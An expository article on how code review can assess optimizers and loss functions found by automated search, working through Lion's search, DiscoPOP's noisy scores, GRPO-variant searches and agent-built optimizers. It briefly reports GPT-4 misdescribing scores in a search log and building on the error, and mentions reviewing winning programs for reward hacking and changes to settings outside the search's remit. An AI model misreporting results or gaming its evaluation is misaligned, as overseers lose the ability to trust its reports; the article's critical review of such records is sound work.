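# What code review can establish about optimizers and loss functions found by automated search

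## Optimizers, loss functions and the searches that write them

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, usually by starting from random values and making many thousands of small corrections. Two pieces of code determine each correction. The loss function, also called the training objective, reduces the network's output to one number that training is meant to lower. The optimizer uses information about that number to change the weights.

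For most of the field's history, people designed optimizers and loss functions by hand. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have also used computers to search for them, and some of the results are in use. One is Lion, an optimizer that a search at Google built from basic mathematical operations. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google uses Lion in production for the model that predicts clicks on search ads. Lion takes only a few lines of code, which any programmer can follow. To review an optimizer or loss function like this, a reviewer has to know what happens in a single step of training.

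### A single training step

The network processes a small batch of examples, the loss function scores the result, and a standard procedure, backpropagation, computes the gradient. The gradient has one entry for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. An entry of 0.1 means that raising the weight by 0.001 raises the loss on this batch by about 0.0001. The optimizer combines the gradient with whatever it has stored from earlier steps and returns an update. The training loop subtracts the update from the weights and fetches the next batch.

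Chen and colleagues write this whole loop in eight lines of code, with the optimizer as one function inside it. The same structure appears as an equation in the work of Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *OPTScientist*:

θ_next = θ − ηU

Here θ stands for the weights, η is the learning rate (a small number that sets the overall step size), and U is whatever the optimizer has built out of the gradient. Optimizers differ in how they build U. Plain gradient descent uses the gradient g as it comes:

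θ ← θ − ηg

Each batch is a small random sample of the data, so the gradient jitters from one step to the next. Momentum smooths it by keeping a running average m of past gradients and stepping along that:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g, then θ ← θ − ηm

With β = 0.9, the newest gradient has a weight of one tenth in the average, and a gradient from ten steps back has about a third of its original weight. Many implementations drop the factor (1 − β). Under a constant gradient, m then settles at ten times the size, so the learning rate must be ten times smaller to compensate. Formulas for the same method often differ in this way.

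Most optimizers also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, separately from the gradient. For plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as adding to the loss a penalty on the squared size of the weights. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that this equivalence fails for Adam, then the most popular optimizer. The paper's corrected version, AdamW, became the standard choice for training language models.

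Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, had introduced the idea underneath. Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Weights with large gradients and weights with small ones then move by similar amounts. AdamW adds the decay outside that division:

```
m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
θ ← θ − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − ηλθ
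```

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero, and λ sets the strength of the decay. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small early in training. AdamW corrects this at step t by dividing m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ, and the hats mark the corrected values.

In this example, a single weight is 0.5, far enough into training that the correction no longer matters. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) provides realistic settings: β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.98 and λ = 0.1. The learning rate is 0.001, the stored averages are m = 0.02 and v = 0.0025, and the new gradient is 0.1.

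- The gradient average becomes 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.028.
- The squared average becomes 0.98 × 0.0025 + 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.00265, whose square root is about 0.0515.
- The ratio of the two is about 0.544, so the gradient part of the step is 0.000544.
- The decay is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00005.
- The new weight is 0.5 − 0.000544 − 0.00005 = 0.499406.

Plain gradient descent would have moved the weight by 0.0001. If every gradient, past and present, had been ten times larger, plain gradient descent would have moved the weight ten times as far, but AdamW would have taken the same step (ignoring ε), because the factor of ten cancels in the ratio.

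AdamW keeps the decay term outside the division, so it decays all weights at the same rate. If the term were inside, where *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it in the older scheme, this weight would shrink by about 0.00097 instead of 0.00005, and a weight with gradients ten times larger would shrink only a tenth as much as this one.

The same λ can mean different amounts of shrinkage in different papers, because Loshchilov and Hutter's formula does not multiply λ by the base learning rate, whereas the version above and Chen and colleagues' code do. At a learning rate of 0.001, λ = 0.1 shrinks the weights by 0.01% per step under the common convention used above and by 10% per step under Loshchilov and Hutter's. Chen and colleagues omit the start-up correction from their printed AdamW for simplicity, but a real run without it would take a first step about three times too large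 with Loshchilov and Hutter's default constants (β₂ = 0.999).

### Muon

AdamW treats each weight on its own. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues released in 2024, works on a whole matrix of weights at once. In the documentation of the widely used PyTorch library, PyTorch's *Muon* has this rule, with G for the matrix of gradients and B for the momentum:

```
B ← μB + G
θ ← θ − ηλθ − η′ · NS(G + μB)
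```

The symbol η′ is the learning rate adjusted for the matrix's shape. NS is the Newton–Schulz iteration, a short sequence of matrix multiplications that approximately orthogonalizes its input. A matrix can stretch some directions more than others, and orthogonalizing it keeps the directions but sets every stretch factor to one. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes this as changing the update's geometry as well as its scale.

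Suppose the momentum matrix stretches one direction by 3 and another by 0.1. A step that simply followed the momentum would barely move in the weak direction. Exact orthogonalization would give both directions a factor of 1. Calculated by hand, PyTorch's default of five rounds gives about 0.7 for the strong direction and 1.1 for the weak one, so the weak direction ends up with the larger factor. Muon's orthogonalization is therefore only approximate, but it still reduces the ratio between the two factors from 30 to 1 to less than 2 to 1.

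In *Muon optimizer*, the original code repository, Jordan reserves Muon for a network's internal matrices and leaves the rest to AdamW, including the embeddings (the table that turns words into lists of numbers) and the output layer. PyTorch's documentation gives the same advice, but its sample code passes Muon every two-dimensional parameter in the model, including the embedding table. Anyone who uses the sample to train a language model will train the embeddings with the wrong optimizer and get no error message.

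People designed Muon, but it is now the baseline that an optimizer discovered by automated search has to beat. Jingyuan Liu and colleagues reported in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) that, with weight decay and a careful adjustment of the update scale, Muon was about twice as compute-efficient as AdamW. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon matched or beat AdamW on models of 30 billion and 72 billion parameters.

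### Losses for text and for preferences

An optimizer lowers whatever number the loss function computes. In pretraining, the main phase of a language model's training, that number is the cross-entropy of next-word prediction. The model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. For a single token, the loss is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 3.0 at a probability of 0.05.

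The loss measured on text held out from training is called the validation loss, and it is the usual measure for comparing optimizers. Some laboratories instead report perplexity, the exponential of this loss. In a November 2026 post, OpenAI reported log-perplexity on its internal code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its recent models. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% on the correct token, and a loss of 0.8 to 45%.

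Cross-entropy trains a model to imitate its training text, whatever the quality of that text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people share. A good model should be able to describe it, but should not present it as true in half of its answers on the subject. Developers therefore follow pretraining with further stages, one of which uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, of which a rater chose one and rejected the other.

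The older way to use such pairs had two stages. Developers first trained a separate reward model to predict the raters' choices, and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model toward high-reward answers. A penalty of strength β kept it close to a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. The answer probabilities that best solve the two-stage problem have a known form: the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that everything sums to one. Turned around, the formula expresses the reward of an answer as β times the logarithm of how much more probable the trained model makes it than the reference model does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That last term is hopeless to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt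 and cancels when one subtracts their rewards. What remains is β times the log-ratio difference:

ρ = log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref is the reference model's. In words, ρ measures how much more the trained model favors the chosen answer over the rejected one than the reference model does. Under a standard statistical model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers the chosen answer is then 1/(1 + exp(−βρ)). Minus the logarithm of that probability is the DPO loss:

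log(1 + exp(−βρ))

Training begins with the model equal to its reference, so ρ = 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose training then raises the chosen answer's log probability by 2 and lowers the rejected one's by 3, and β is 0.1. Then ρ = 5, βρ = 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. The gradient from this pair is scaled by 1/(1 + exp(βρ)), which has also fallen, from 0.5 to 0.38. This factor is largest for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

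Developers can use a different curve. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) let the loss be any function that turns βρ into a number. Human researchers had already tried a squared error and a hinge, which is a straight slope that goes flat once βρ passes 1. Because only one short function has to be written, the loss is also a convenient target for a search.

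### Three products of automated discovery

The oldest relevant method is modelled on biological evolution. A computer keeps a population of short programs, copies a good one, alters a statement at random, trains a small network with the altered program and scores the result. It then repeats the process with copies of the programs that score well. Chen and colleagues found Lion with such a search, which they started from AdamW.

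Lu and colleagues replaced random alteration with a language model. They showed OpenAI's GPT-4 several known loss functions with their scores and asked it to write a new one in code. They then ran quick validity tests, trained a model with the new loss and reported the score back to GPT-4 for another attempt. In a preliminary run on image classification, GPT-4 first proposed a smoothed version of cross-entropy, then a variant of squared error, and then a combination of the two, which improved accuracy again. The main run, on preference pairs, produced DiscoPOP, a blend of two simple losses.

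OPTScientist, by Li and colleagues, combines the two approaches. It runs an evolutionary search in which language-model agents divide the work of proposing hypotheses, writing candidates, testing them and criticizing the results. The agents must write optimizers in a small purpose-built language rather than arbitrary Python. Before any training run, a compiler rejects candidates whose parts do not fit together. The best optimizer found, RS-MR, takes Muon-like steps with extra normalization and damping, and it beat Muon in the paper's own benchmark. Like Muon, it handles only matrix parameters and needs AdamW for the rest.

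A different line of research, dating back to 2016, trains a neural network to be the optimizer. The network receives statistics about each weight's gradients and outputs the update. Training one such network, VeLO, took 4,000 months of computing on Google's TPU chips, roughly ten times what it took to train GPT-3, but VeLO failed to generalize to models above 600 million parameters. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, trained a much simpler learned optimizer in 4.5 GPU hours on 8-by-8-pixel images, and it worked stably on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters.

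Learned optimizers have no readable rule. A reviewer can read the code around Celo2's network and work out how large each step will be, because the last lines rescale the output to a fixed size. But the direction of the step depends on the network's weights, which a reader can't interpret. Code review therefore isn't useful for learned optimizers, but it suits evolved programs and code written by language models.

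### AI contributions to current models

Published searches like these are probably a poor guide to how much of this work the large laboratories do. The clearest public statement comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in the same November 2026 post on perplexity. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the year's steep improvement in pretraining mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation, and adds that the most recent models already contain "meaningful design contributions coming from AI".

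The footnote does not name the contributions, which could as easily be network architectures or recipes for mixing data as optimizers or losses. It is therefore not good evidence that OpenAI trained its latest model with a machine-written optimizer. Pachocki considers an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining conceivable as soon as 2027, and thinks work on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up. If he is even partly right, reviewers will see many more machine-written components than they do now and will have less time for each.

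These components are short programs, which is a reason for optimism about reviewing them. Chen and colleagues chose to search over programs partly because people can analyze and understand them more easily than neural networks, and a reader who has followed the AdamW example above can already work through most of Lion by hand. But a training run applies those few lines many thousands of times, to billions of weights, using data that isn't in the code, and people then use the resulting model. This leaves open what a reviewer can establish by reading every line.

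## What the candidate was selected for

The searched component under review is an optimizer or loss function that an automated search kept because it scored well on some small training jobs. Nobody designed it to meet a specification, and until somebody runs further tests, those scores are the only evidence that it works. A reviewer should therefore begin with the search record, which is the log of candidates, scores, test tasks and selection rules. The published record for Lion is detailed enough to follow step by step.

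### The search that found Lion

Chen and colleagues wrote each candidate optimizer as a list of statements, each of which applies one function to existing variables or constants. A candidate receives the weights, the gradient and the learning rate. It can also keep two extra variables from one training step to the next, as AdamW does, so no candidate could need more memory than AdamW. The paper's main text counts 45 available functions, and its appendix lists 43. Most are ordinary functions such as square roots, sines and signs. Chen and colleagues left out loops and conditions after early experiments with them brought no improvement.

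Good programs are very rare in this space. The best of more than 2 million randomly sampled programs was still clearly worse than AdamW. The search therefore started with a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW and improved it in small steps. At each step, it picked two programs at random and copied the one with the better score (tournament selection). It then changed the copy, scored it, added it to the population and removed the oldest program.

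Each change, or mutation, inserted a random statement, deleted a statement, or altered one argument of a statement. The starting program has nine statements. One computes the weight decay and the next adds it to the update. If the search deletes the line that adds the decay, the result is a valid program, AdamW without weight decay. The line that computes the decay is then redundant, meaning it runs but does not affect the output. If the search instead deletes the line that computes the decay, the next line refers to a variable that doesn't exist, so the search throws the program away and mutates the parent again.

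The authors allowed redundant statements because a useful change often takes several lines, and the search could change only one at a time. By the end of a run, about 70% of statements were redundant.

Because the programs contain so much dead code, many of them compute the same thing in different ways. Before training anything, the search computed a fingerprint of how each program's outputs depend on its inputs, and reused the old score if an earlier program had the same fingerprint. A run generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but had to train networks with only 20,000 to 30,000 of them. Even so, each run occupied 100 of Google's TPU v2 chips for about 72 hours. Five searches started from AdamW, and another round started from the best program found so far. The total came to about 3,000 chip-days, equivalent to ten runs.

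The cache probably weakens a protection against lucky scores. This kind of evolution removes the oldest program, so a family of programs normally survives only if its new members also score well. But if an equivalent copy receives the stored score, as the paper describes, a lucky score can persist without a second training run.

As a control, the researchers gave four times as much computing to a search that could change only AdamW's constants, and the full search still clearly beat it. So, at least on the small tasks, the gain came from the form of the programs and not just from better constants.

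### Small tasks, large targets

Scoring 20,000 optimizers on real training jobs would take too much compute, so the search used proxy tasks, which are small jobs that stand in for the real one. Each had to finish within about 20 minutes on one chip. The image task trained a three-layer classifier on a tenth of the ImageNet collection, with pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The language task trained a two-layer model with a vocabulary of 3,000 tokens on snippets of 32 tokens, about 41 million tokens in all. The search scored each optimizer by the trained model's accuracy or perplexity on validation data.

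The jobs Lion was meant for can be more than 10,000 times larger than the proxy tasks and take days on 512 newer chips. The largest language model the authors pretrained with Lion has 7.5 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, over 7,000 times as many as the proxy. At that scale, Lion's perplexity, the measure used to score candidates on the language proxy, was no better than that of Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam.

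The authors measured how this kind of failure develops during a search by testing the programs from a run on a task about 500 times larger than the proxy. At first both scores improved. Later the proxy score kept rising while results on the larger task got worse, which the authors call meta-overfitting. This began after about 15% of the search in one run and about 90% in another. Half of 50 runs meta-overfitted early, and the rest formed a long tail. Runs that meta-overfitted later produced programs that did better on the larger task.

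The program with the highest search score is often the wrong one to keep. "Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms" addresses this by testing programs in stages. The researchers tried promising programs from the search on a task ten times larger than the proxy, then tried those that beat the baseline there on a task 100 times larger than the proxy. This is a sensible design, but a target 10,000 times larger than the proxy is still 100 times larger than the last stage. The researchers also chose Lion partly by judgment. They cite its simplicity and low memory use alongside its scores, and they simplified the winning program by hand before publishing it.

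The results of a search depend heavily on these choices. When the authors reduced the amount of data in the proxy task, they tended to get optimizers with stronger regularization, including one that sets the weight decay from the dot product of the gradient and the weights. When they cut the search short, they got simple variants of AdamW. The search couldn't have produced Muon however long it ran, because none of the functions in the appendix multiplies two matrices.

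A search can also turn up properties that it didn't select for. In a later test on a larger image classifier, Lion did best with batches of 4,096 examples and AdamW with batches of 256. Large batches are convenient in big training runs, but the search couldn't have selected for this property because both proxy tasks used batches of 64.

### One hundred losses with one score each

Lu and colleagues ran a far smaller search for DiscoPOP, evaluating about 100 losses. GPT-4 was given the scores of earlier losses and generated each new one with a short explanation. If the code passed the unit tests, the system used it to tune a model with 7 billion parameters, which took about half an hour on eight A100 chips.

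The score came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. GPT-4 grades the answers from 0 to 10, and the score is the average grade. GPT-4 therefore both invented the losses and graded the models trained with them.

The unit tests checked mechanical matters, such as whether a loss returned one number for each preference pair. Of the first 18 proposals in the published run log, four failed these tests, but another with a much worse fault passed. GPT-4 proposed it as DPO with label smoothing, a technique that makes the training labels less absolute. Half of the loss pulls the predicted probability that a rater prefers the chosen answer toward 90%. The other half, apparently because of a coding slip, pulls it toward zero. The two halves average to a target of 45%, so the loss is lowest when the model leans slightly toward the *rejected* answer. The system trained a model with this loss and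 recorded a score of 6.425, the lowest in that part of the log. GPT-4 then wrote that label smoothing might not suit the task. A reviewer with the formula for DPO at hand would have found the fault in a few minutes.

The scores at the top of the list are very close together:

| Loss | MT-Bench score | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DBAQL, the top scorer | 7.978 | +0.090 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | +0.028 |
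| DPO | 7.888 | |
| DPO, model released by Hugging Face | 7.810 | −0.078 |
| DPO with a small margin | 7.709 | −0.178 |

Across 160 graded answers, DPO's score amounts to 1,262 points out of a possible 1,600. DiscoPOP got four or five points more, a lead that a single answer graded 9 instead of 4 would account for.

The last two rows give an idea of the noise. The Hugging Face model used the same formula as DPO and scored 0.078 lower, nearly three times DiscoPOP's lead. The margin variant, GPT-4's first proposal in the log, subtracts 0.1 from the log-ratio difference ρ before multiplying by β. Since β was 0.05, this shifts the input to the loss by only 0.005 and changes the gradient at the start of training by 0.25%. The variant is practically the same loss as DPO, but it scored 0.178 lower.

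Picking the best of many noisy scores tends to exaggerate the winner's lead. If 100 equally good candidates get one noisy score each, the highest will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations too high through luck alone. Judging by the Hugging Face model, the standard deviation of MT-Bench scores in this setup is about 0.055; judging by the margin variant, it is about 0.13. The highest of 100 equally good losses would then score between 0.14 and 0.3 too high, while the top scorer's measured lead over DPO was 0.09. These are rough figures, because each estimate of the noise rests on a single pair of models and many of the 100 losses were plainly worse than DPO. But even with only 20 serious contenders, luck would add 0.10 to 0.24, so the MT-Bench scores are no reason to prefer any of the discovered losses to DPO.

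The authors listed seven discovered losses that had scored above DPO in the search and retested them on other tasks. DBAQL fell below DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, another chat benchmark, while DiscoPOP held up fairly consistently, so they chose DiscoPOP even though it ranked sixth of the seven on the search score. This was much better than choosing by search score alone, but it made the held-out tasks part of the selection. The best score among seven equally good candidates is, on average, about 1.35 standard deviations too high by chance. A fully independent test would need tasks that played no part in the choice.

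The explanations in such a log deserve little trust. After the margin variant scored 7.709, GPT-4 wrote that it had outperformed the hinge and squared-error losses, although the prompt listed higher scores for both (7.881 and 7.84). Two candidates later, it described a score of 7.7375 as slightly better than DPO's 7.8875. Both times, GPT-4 built its next proposal on the mistake.

### Searches for reinforcement-learning losses

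Newer searches work on the losses used in reinforcement learning. The usual starting point is GRPO, a popular method for training language models on problems with checkable answers. The model writes a group of answers to each problem and every answer gets a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one answer out of eight is correct, its advantage is about +2.6 and each wrong answer gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about that problem from the rewards.

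*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang et al., March 2026) describes POISE, a system of agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro that proposes, codes and tests changes to GRPO. POISE used each of 63 variants to train a math model of 1.5 billion parameters on 5,000 problems, then scored the result by a weighted average over six math benchmarks. GRPO scored 47.8 and the best variant, VM-AV-GRPO, scored 52.5. Fewer than half of the variants beat GRPO.

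The paper labels these results as held-out. The benchmarks were separate from the training problems, but the selector used the same weighted average to guide the search. The score of 52.5 is therefore the best of 64 and is partly due to luck.

Most of the gain, 3.3 of the 4.6 points, comes from AIME25, the 2025 edition of an American high-school math contest. It has 30 problems, and the benchmark counts a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds. GRPO's model solved 8 problems and VM-AV-GRPO's solved 13. Results on this contest appear to vary a lot from run to run, since the model trained with another variant, DSV-GRPO, solved four more problems than GRPO's on AIME25 and four fewer on the 2024 edition. The results table gives one score per benchmark for each variant, with no error range, so it can't show how much of the gain a second run would reproduce.

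VM-AV-GRPO descends from AV-GRPO, which scored 50.9, three points more than GRPO. Xia and colleagues associate that improvement with what they call analytic-variance scaling, but the formulas give a further reason for doubt. Where GRPO divides by σ, AV-GRPO divides by the square root of the difference between the mean squared reward and the square of the mean reward, which is the textbook way to compute the same standard deviation. As printed, the two formulas differ only in how they handle values of σ close to zero. AV-GRPO also had a stricter penalty for badly formatted answers and a weaker push toward varied ones, and the paper does caution that the gain belongs to the whole set of changes. The three points must therefore come from those other changes, from the treatment of near-zero values or from noise, and the name in the record describes almost nothing that changed relative to GRPO.

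In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) used a design closer to Lion's funnel. Over 300 rounds, their system trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each candidate and tested it on six math benchmarks. Ten candidates beat GRPO. The researchers then moved to a 14-billion-parameter model and added tests in coding, finance, science and abstract reasoning. Three candidates improved significantly on GRPO in every area. The best scores rose from 67.5 to 80.0 on a benchmark listed as AMC32, from 20.0 to 31.7 on AIME 2024 and from 45.9 to 51.0 on OlympiadBench.

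This is stronger evidence than POISE offers, because the winners had to pass at a larger scale and on subjects that the search never scored. The headline numbers still come from small tests. All the AMC32 scores are multiples of 2.5, which suggests 40 problems, so a gain of 12.5 points would be five problems. Xu and colleagues also included a language model's rating of each algorithm's quality in the search score, alongside accuracy, so the search partly selected for algorithms that a language model rates highly. A term like "analytic-variance scaling" might raise that rating.

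### Questions to put to a record

A reviewer should find out which score the search used and whether the claimed result reuses it. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (Marfinetz, 2025) describes a search that evolved a population of 50 optimizers for 50 generations, scoring them mainly by test accuracy on three small image datasets. The evolved optimizer beat Adam in a final comparison that used the same score on the same three datasets. Marfinetz acknowledges that the result comes from a single evolutionary run and includes no comparison with Lion. The result is decent evidence about those three tasks over 1,000 training steps, but about very little else.

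A candidate can also win by cheating, because its code runs inside the training job and may be able to change settings that the search meant to hold fixed. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), another search for reinforcement-learning algorithms, reviewed the code of every winning program for reward hacking, violations of the evaluation rules and changes to settings outside the part that the search was supposed to modify. Code review is well suited to finding these problems, and a record should state whether anyone has done it.

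The scale of the tests matters most when the real job takes a lot of compute. Lion's search tested candidates on tasks 10,000 times smaller than the real job. DiscoPOP's search had hardly any difference in scale, because preference tuning takes little enough compute to run in full for every candidate. Its weakness was noise in the scores. To judge how much the noise inflated the winner's score, a reviewer needs to know how many candidates the search scored, including unreported ones. The inflation grows slowly with that number. If all candidates are equally good, the top score is about 1.5 standard deviations too high with ten candidates and about 4 with 25,000.

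Retraining the winner and the baseline with fresh random seeds removes this bias, as long as the comparison excludes the score that won. Small leads take many runs to confirm. With the noise estimated above, confirming DiscoPOP's lead of 0.028 on MT-Bench would take between 30 and 160 training runs for each loss. A record that shows a lead of this size from one run per candidate doesn't establish a ranking.

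The reviewer should also list what the search never measured. Every candidate in the DiscoPOP search was trained with β = 0.05, and models later trained with DiscoPOP failed to converge at some other values. The scores in all of these searches covered image recognition, text prediction, chat answers or math, plus one language model's opinion of the algorithms. None of the searches included a safety test, so a winning component would not have scored lower for making models more inclined to flatter their users.

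## Cutting the code down to the lines that matter

The scores in Lion's search record are for a longer program than the one people use. Chen and colleagues published Lion at three stages, with 21, 12 and 6 statements, so a reader can check every cut.

### Lion's raw program

The raw program below has rounded constants and some shortened variable names. In it, w stands for the weights, g for the gradient, and lr for the current value of the learning-rate schedule. The program keeps m and v from one step to the next.

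```
 1  g ← clip(g, lr)
 2  m ← clip(m, lr)                  redundant
 3  p ← sqrt(0.627)                  redundant
 4  q ← sign(v)                      redundant
 5  q ← v − v                        redundant
 6  g ← arcsin(g)
 7  m ← interp(g, v, 0.89999998)
 8  s ← m · m
 9  v ← interp(g, m, 1.109133)
10  p ← tanh(p)                      redundant
11  lr ← lr · 0.000217
12  update ← m · lr
13  s ← sqrt(s)
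14  update ← update / s
15  decay ← lr · 0.460
16  s ← square(s)                    redundant
17  decay ← decay · w
18  m ← cosh(update)
19  lr ← tan(1.457)                  redundant
20  update ← update + decay
21  lr ← cos(p)                      redundant
    return update, m, v
```

The function clip(g, c) scales the whole gradient down, if necessary, so that its length is at most c. The function interp(x, y, a) is a weighted average, (1 − a)x + ay. For example, AdamW's running average of the gradient is interp(g, m, 0.9).

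Software found the eight redundant statements by going through the program from top to bottom and recording which statements each variable's value depends on. A statement can be removed if none of the three returned values depends on it. For instance, line 2 clips m, but line 7 overwrites m without reading it. Lines 19 and 21, which replace the learning rate with a constant, are also redundant because no line after 15 uses the learning rate and the training loop supplies a fresh value at the next step.

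The software has to keep line 18, the hyperbolic cosine, because m is one of the returned values. A reader who follows the program into the next step can see that this line is useless too, because the loop passes m back in, line 2 clips it to no effect, and line 7 overwrites it. The optimizer therefore doesn't have to store m, so Lion keeps one number per weight where AdamW keeps two. In one of Chen and colleagues' image-classification jobs, AdamW needed at least 16 TPU v4 chips and Lion needed eight.

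All of these deletions are safe because the functions in the search language only return values. In ordinary Python, a line whose result goes unused can still change an array in place or draw from the random number generator, so deleting it could change the rest of the run.

### Exact rewritings

Lines 8, 13 and 14 divide m by the square root of m². The result is +1 where m is positive and −1 where it is negative, so Chen and colleagues replaced the three lines with the sign function. That function was among the operations available to the search. The search probably produced the division instead because it started from AdamW, which divides m by the square root of v.

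The rewriting is exact except at and very near zero. If m is zero, the raw program computes 0/0, which produces an invalid value that spreads through the network. This can happen to a weight whose gradients have all been zero so far, such as the embedding of a word that hasn't appeared yet. In 32-bit arithmetic, the square of a number below about 10⁻²³ also rounds to zero, and the division then gives infinity. The published version is safer because the sign of zero is zero.

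The raw program multiplies the step and the weight decay by the learning rate separately. The 12-statement version adds them first and multiplies once, which gives the same update. Chen and colleagues describe that version as the raw program without its redundant statements, but it also contains this rearrangement. The rearrangement changes the input to the cosine line, which is harmless only because nothing uses that line's output.

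### Lines removed after a test

Chen and colleagues deleted the clip in line 1 and the arcsine in line 6 because they saw no drop in quality without them. This experimental evidence covers only the kinds of training runs they tried.

The formula gives some further evidence that the arcsine can be deleted safely. The arcsine of a small number is almost the number itself. For example, the arcsine of 0.1 is about 0.1002. If the learning-rate schedule peaks at 1, as the rescaling in line 11 suggests, the clip limits the whole gradient to a length of 1. Most of its entries are then tiny, and the arcsine barely changes them. The order of deletion matters because the arcsine is undefined above 1, so deleting only the clip could produce invalid values.

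Removing the clip can make a large difference because the clip shrinks large gradients most. If it shrank every gradient by the same factor, it would have almost no effect, since the sign function ignores the overall size of the momentum. Suppose a weight has had a steady gradient of 1 for a long time and one corrupted batch gives it a gradient of −1,000. With Lion's published constants and no clip, the stored momentum falls from 1 to about −9, and the weight moves in the wrong direction for about 220 steps before normal gradients outweigh the bad batch. If a clip had reduced the −1,000 to −1, the weight would never have moved in the wrong direction.

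A run without such a batch would show no drop in quality. Many training scripts also clip gradients before passing them to the optimizer, and in those scripts the deletion hardly matters. A reviewer should find out whether the runs behind a "no quality drop" claim clipped gradients elsewhere, and whether the planned run will.

### Two constants become one

After these cuts, the raw program still has two interpolations:

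m ← interp(g, v, a), then v ← interp(g, m, b)

The search found a = 0.89999998 and b = 1.109133. The value of b is odd, since a normal weighted average uses a number between 0 and 1. Here the second line adds 1.109 times m and subtracts 0.109 times the gradient. Substituting the first line into the second gives

v ← (1 − b)g + b[(1 − a)g + av] = (1 − ab)g + ab·v

This is a single ordinary average, interp(g, v, ab). Chen and colleagues are right that one interpolation can replace two, and the published program uses it:

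```
update ← sign(interp(g, m, β₁))
m ← interp(g, m, β₂)
update ← lr · (update + λw)
```

The stored variable v is now called m, β₁ is a, and β₂ should be ab. The paper rounds a and b to 0.9 and 1.1 and multiplies them to get 0.99. This rounding matters because the average covers roughly 1/(1 − ab) steps, and ab is very close to 1.

| Version | a | b | Factor ab | Average over about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
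| Raw program | 0.89999998 | 1.109133 | 0.9982 | 560 steps |
| 12-statement version, as printed | 0.899 | 1.109 | 0.9970 | 330 steps |
| Published Lion | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 100 steps |

Cutting b by 0.8% makes the memory more than five times shorter. A gradient from 500 steps ago has 41% of the weight of the newest one in the raw program, but only 0.7% in published Lion. The 12-statement version has a smaller error of the same kind, because it prints 0.899 for a number that is 0.9 to seven decimal places. The search's value of b is only 0.2% below 1.1111, above which the product exceeds 1 and the momentum grows without limit.

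Lion therefore has the same structure as the program that won the search, apart from the clip and the arcsine, but a much shorter memory. This doesn't make Lion a worse optimizer. Chen and colleagues ran their large evaluations with β₂ at 0.99, or 0.98 for most of the language models, and found that lower values made training more stable. A reviewer should judge Lion by those evaluations and not by the search scores, which belong to a different optimizer.

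The same paper shows that a further cut of this kind would have been a mistake. Using one constant for both purposes would save another line, because the program could update the momentum and then take its sign. Chen and colleagues tried this with 0.9 and with 0.99 on two image classifiers. Accuracy was 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points lower than with Lion, and also lower than with AdamW. Reading the program gives no hint that the second constant adds about a point of accuracy.

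### Stacks that resist reduction

Lion's program can be cut to six statements because most of the raw code was clutter. Optimizers assembled by coding agents (language models that write and run code on their own) are harder to shorten. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Prime Intellect let two such agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, work for two weeks on a public contest started by Keller Jordan. Contestants train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. They may change the optimizer, its schedules, the starting weights and some settings, but not the model or the data.

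The agents made about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time. Later entries have needed fewer steps, including one on the contest's leaderboard by October 2026 that took 2,690.

The 2,930-step entry uses Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon, for some matrices and SOAP, another matrix optimizer, for others. It also has its own damping rule, a minimum update size relative to the weights, non-standard AdamW constants and a learning-rate schedule planned for 3,050 steps, although the model reaches the target earlier. The agents took most of these parts from public entries by people. When Prime Intellect required them to find new ideas, they couldn't improve on the baseline.

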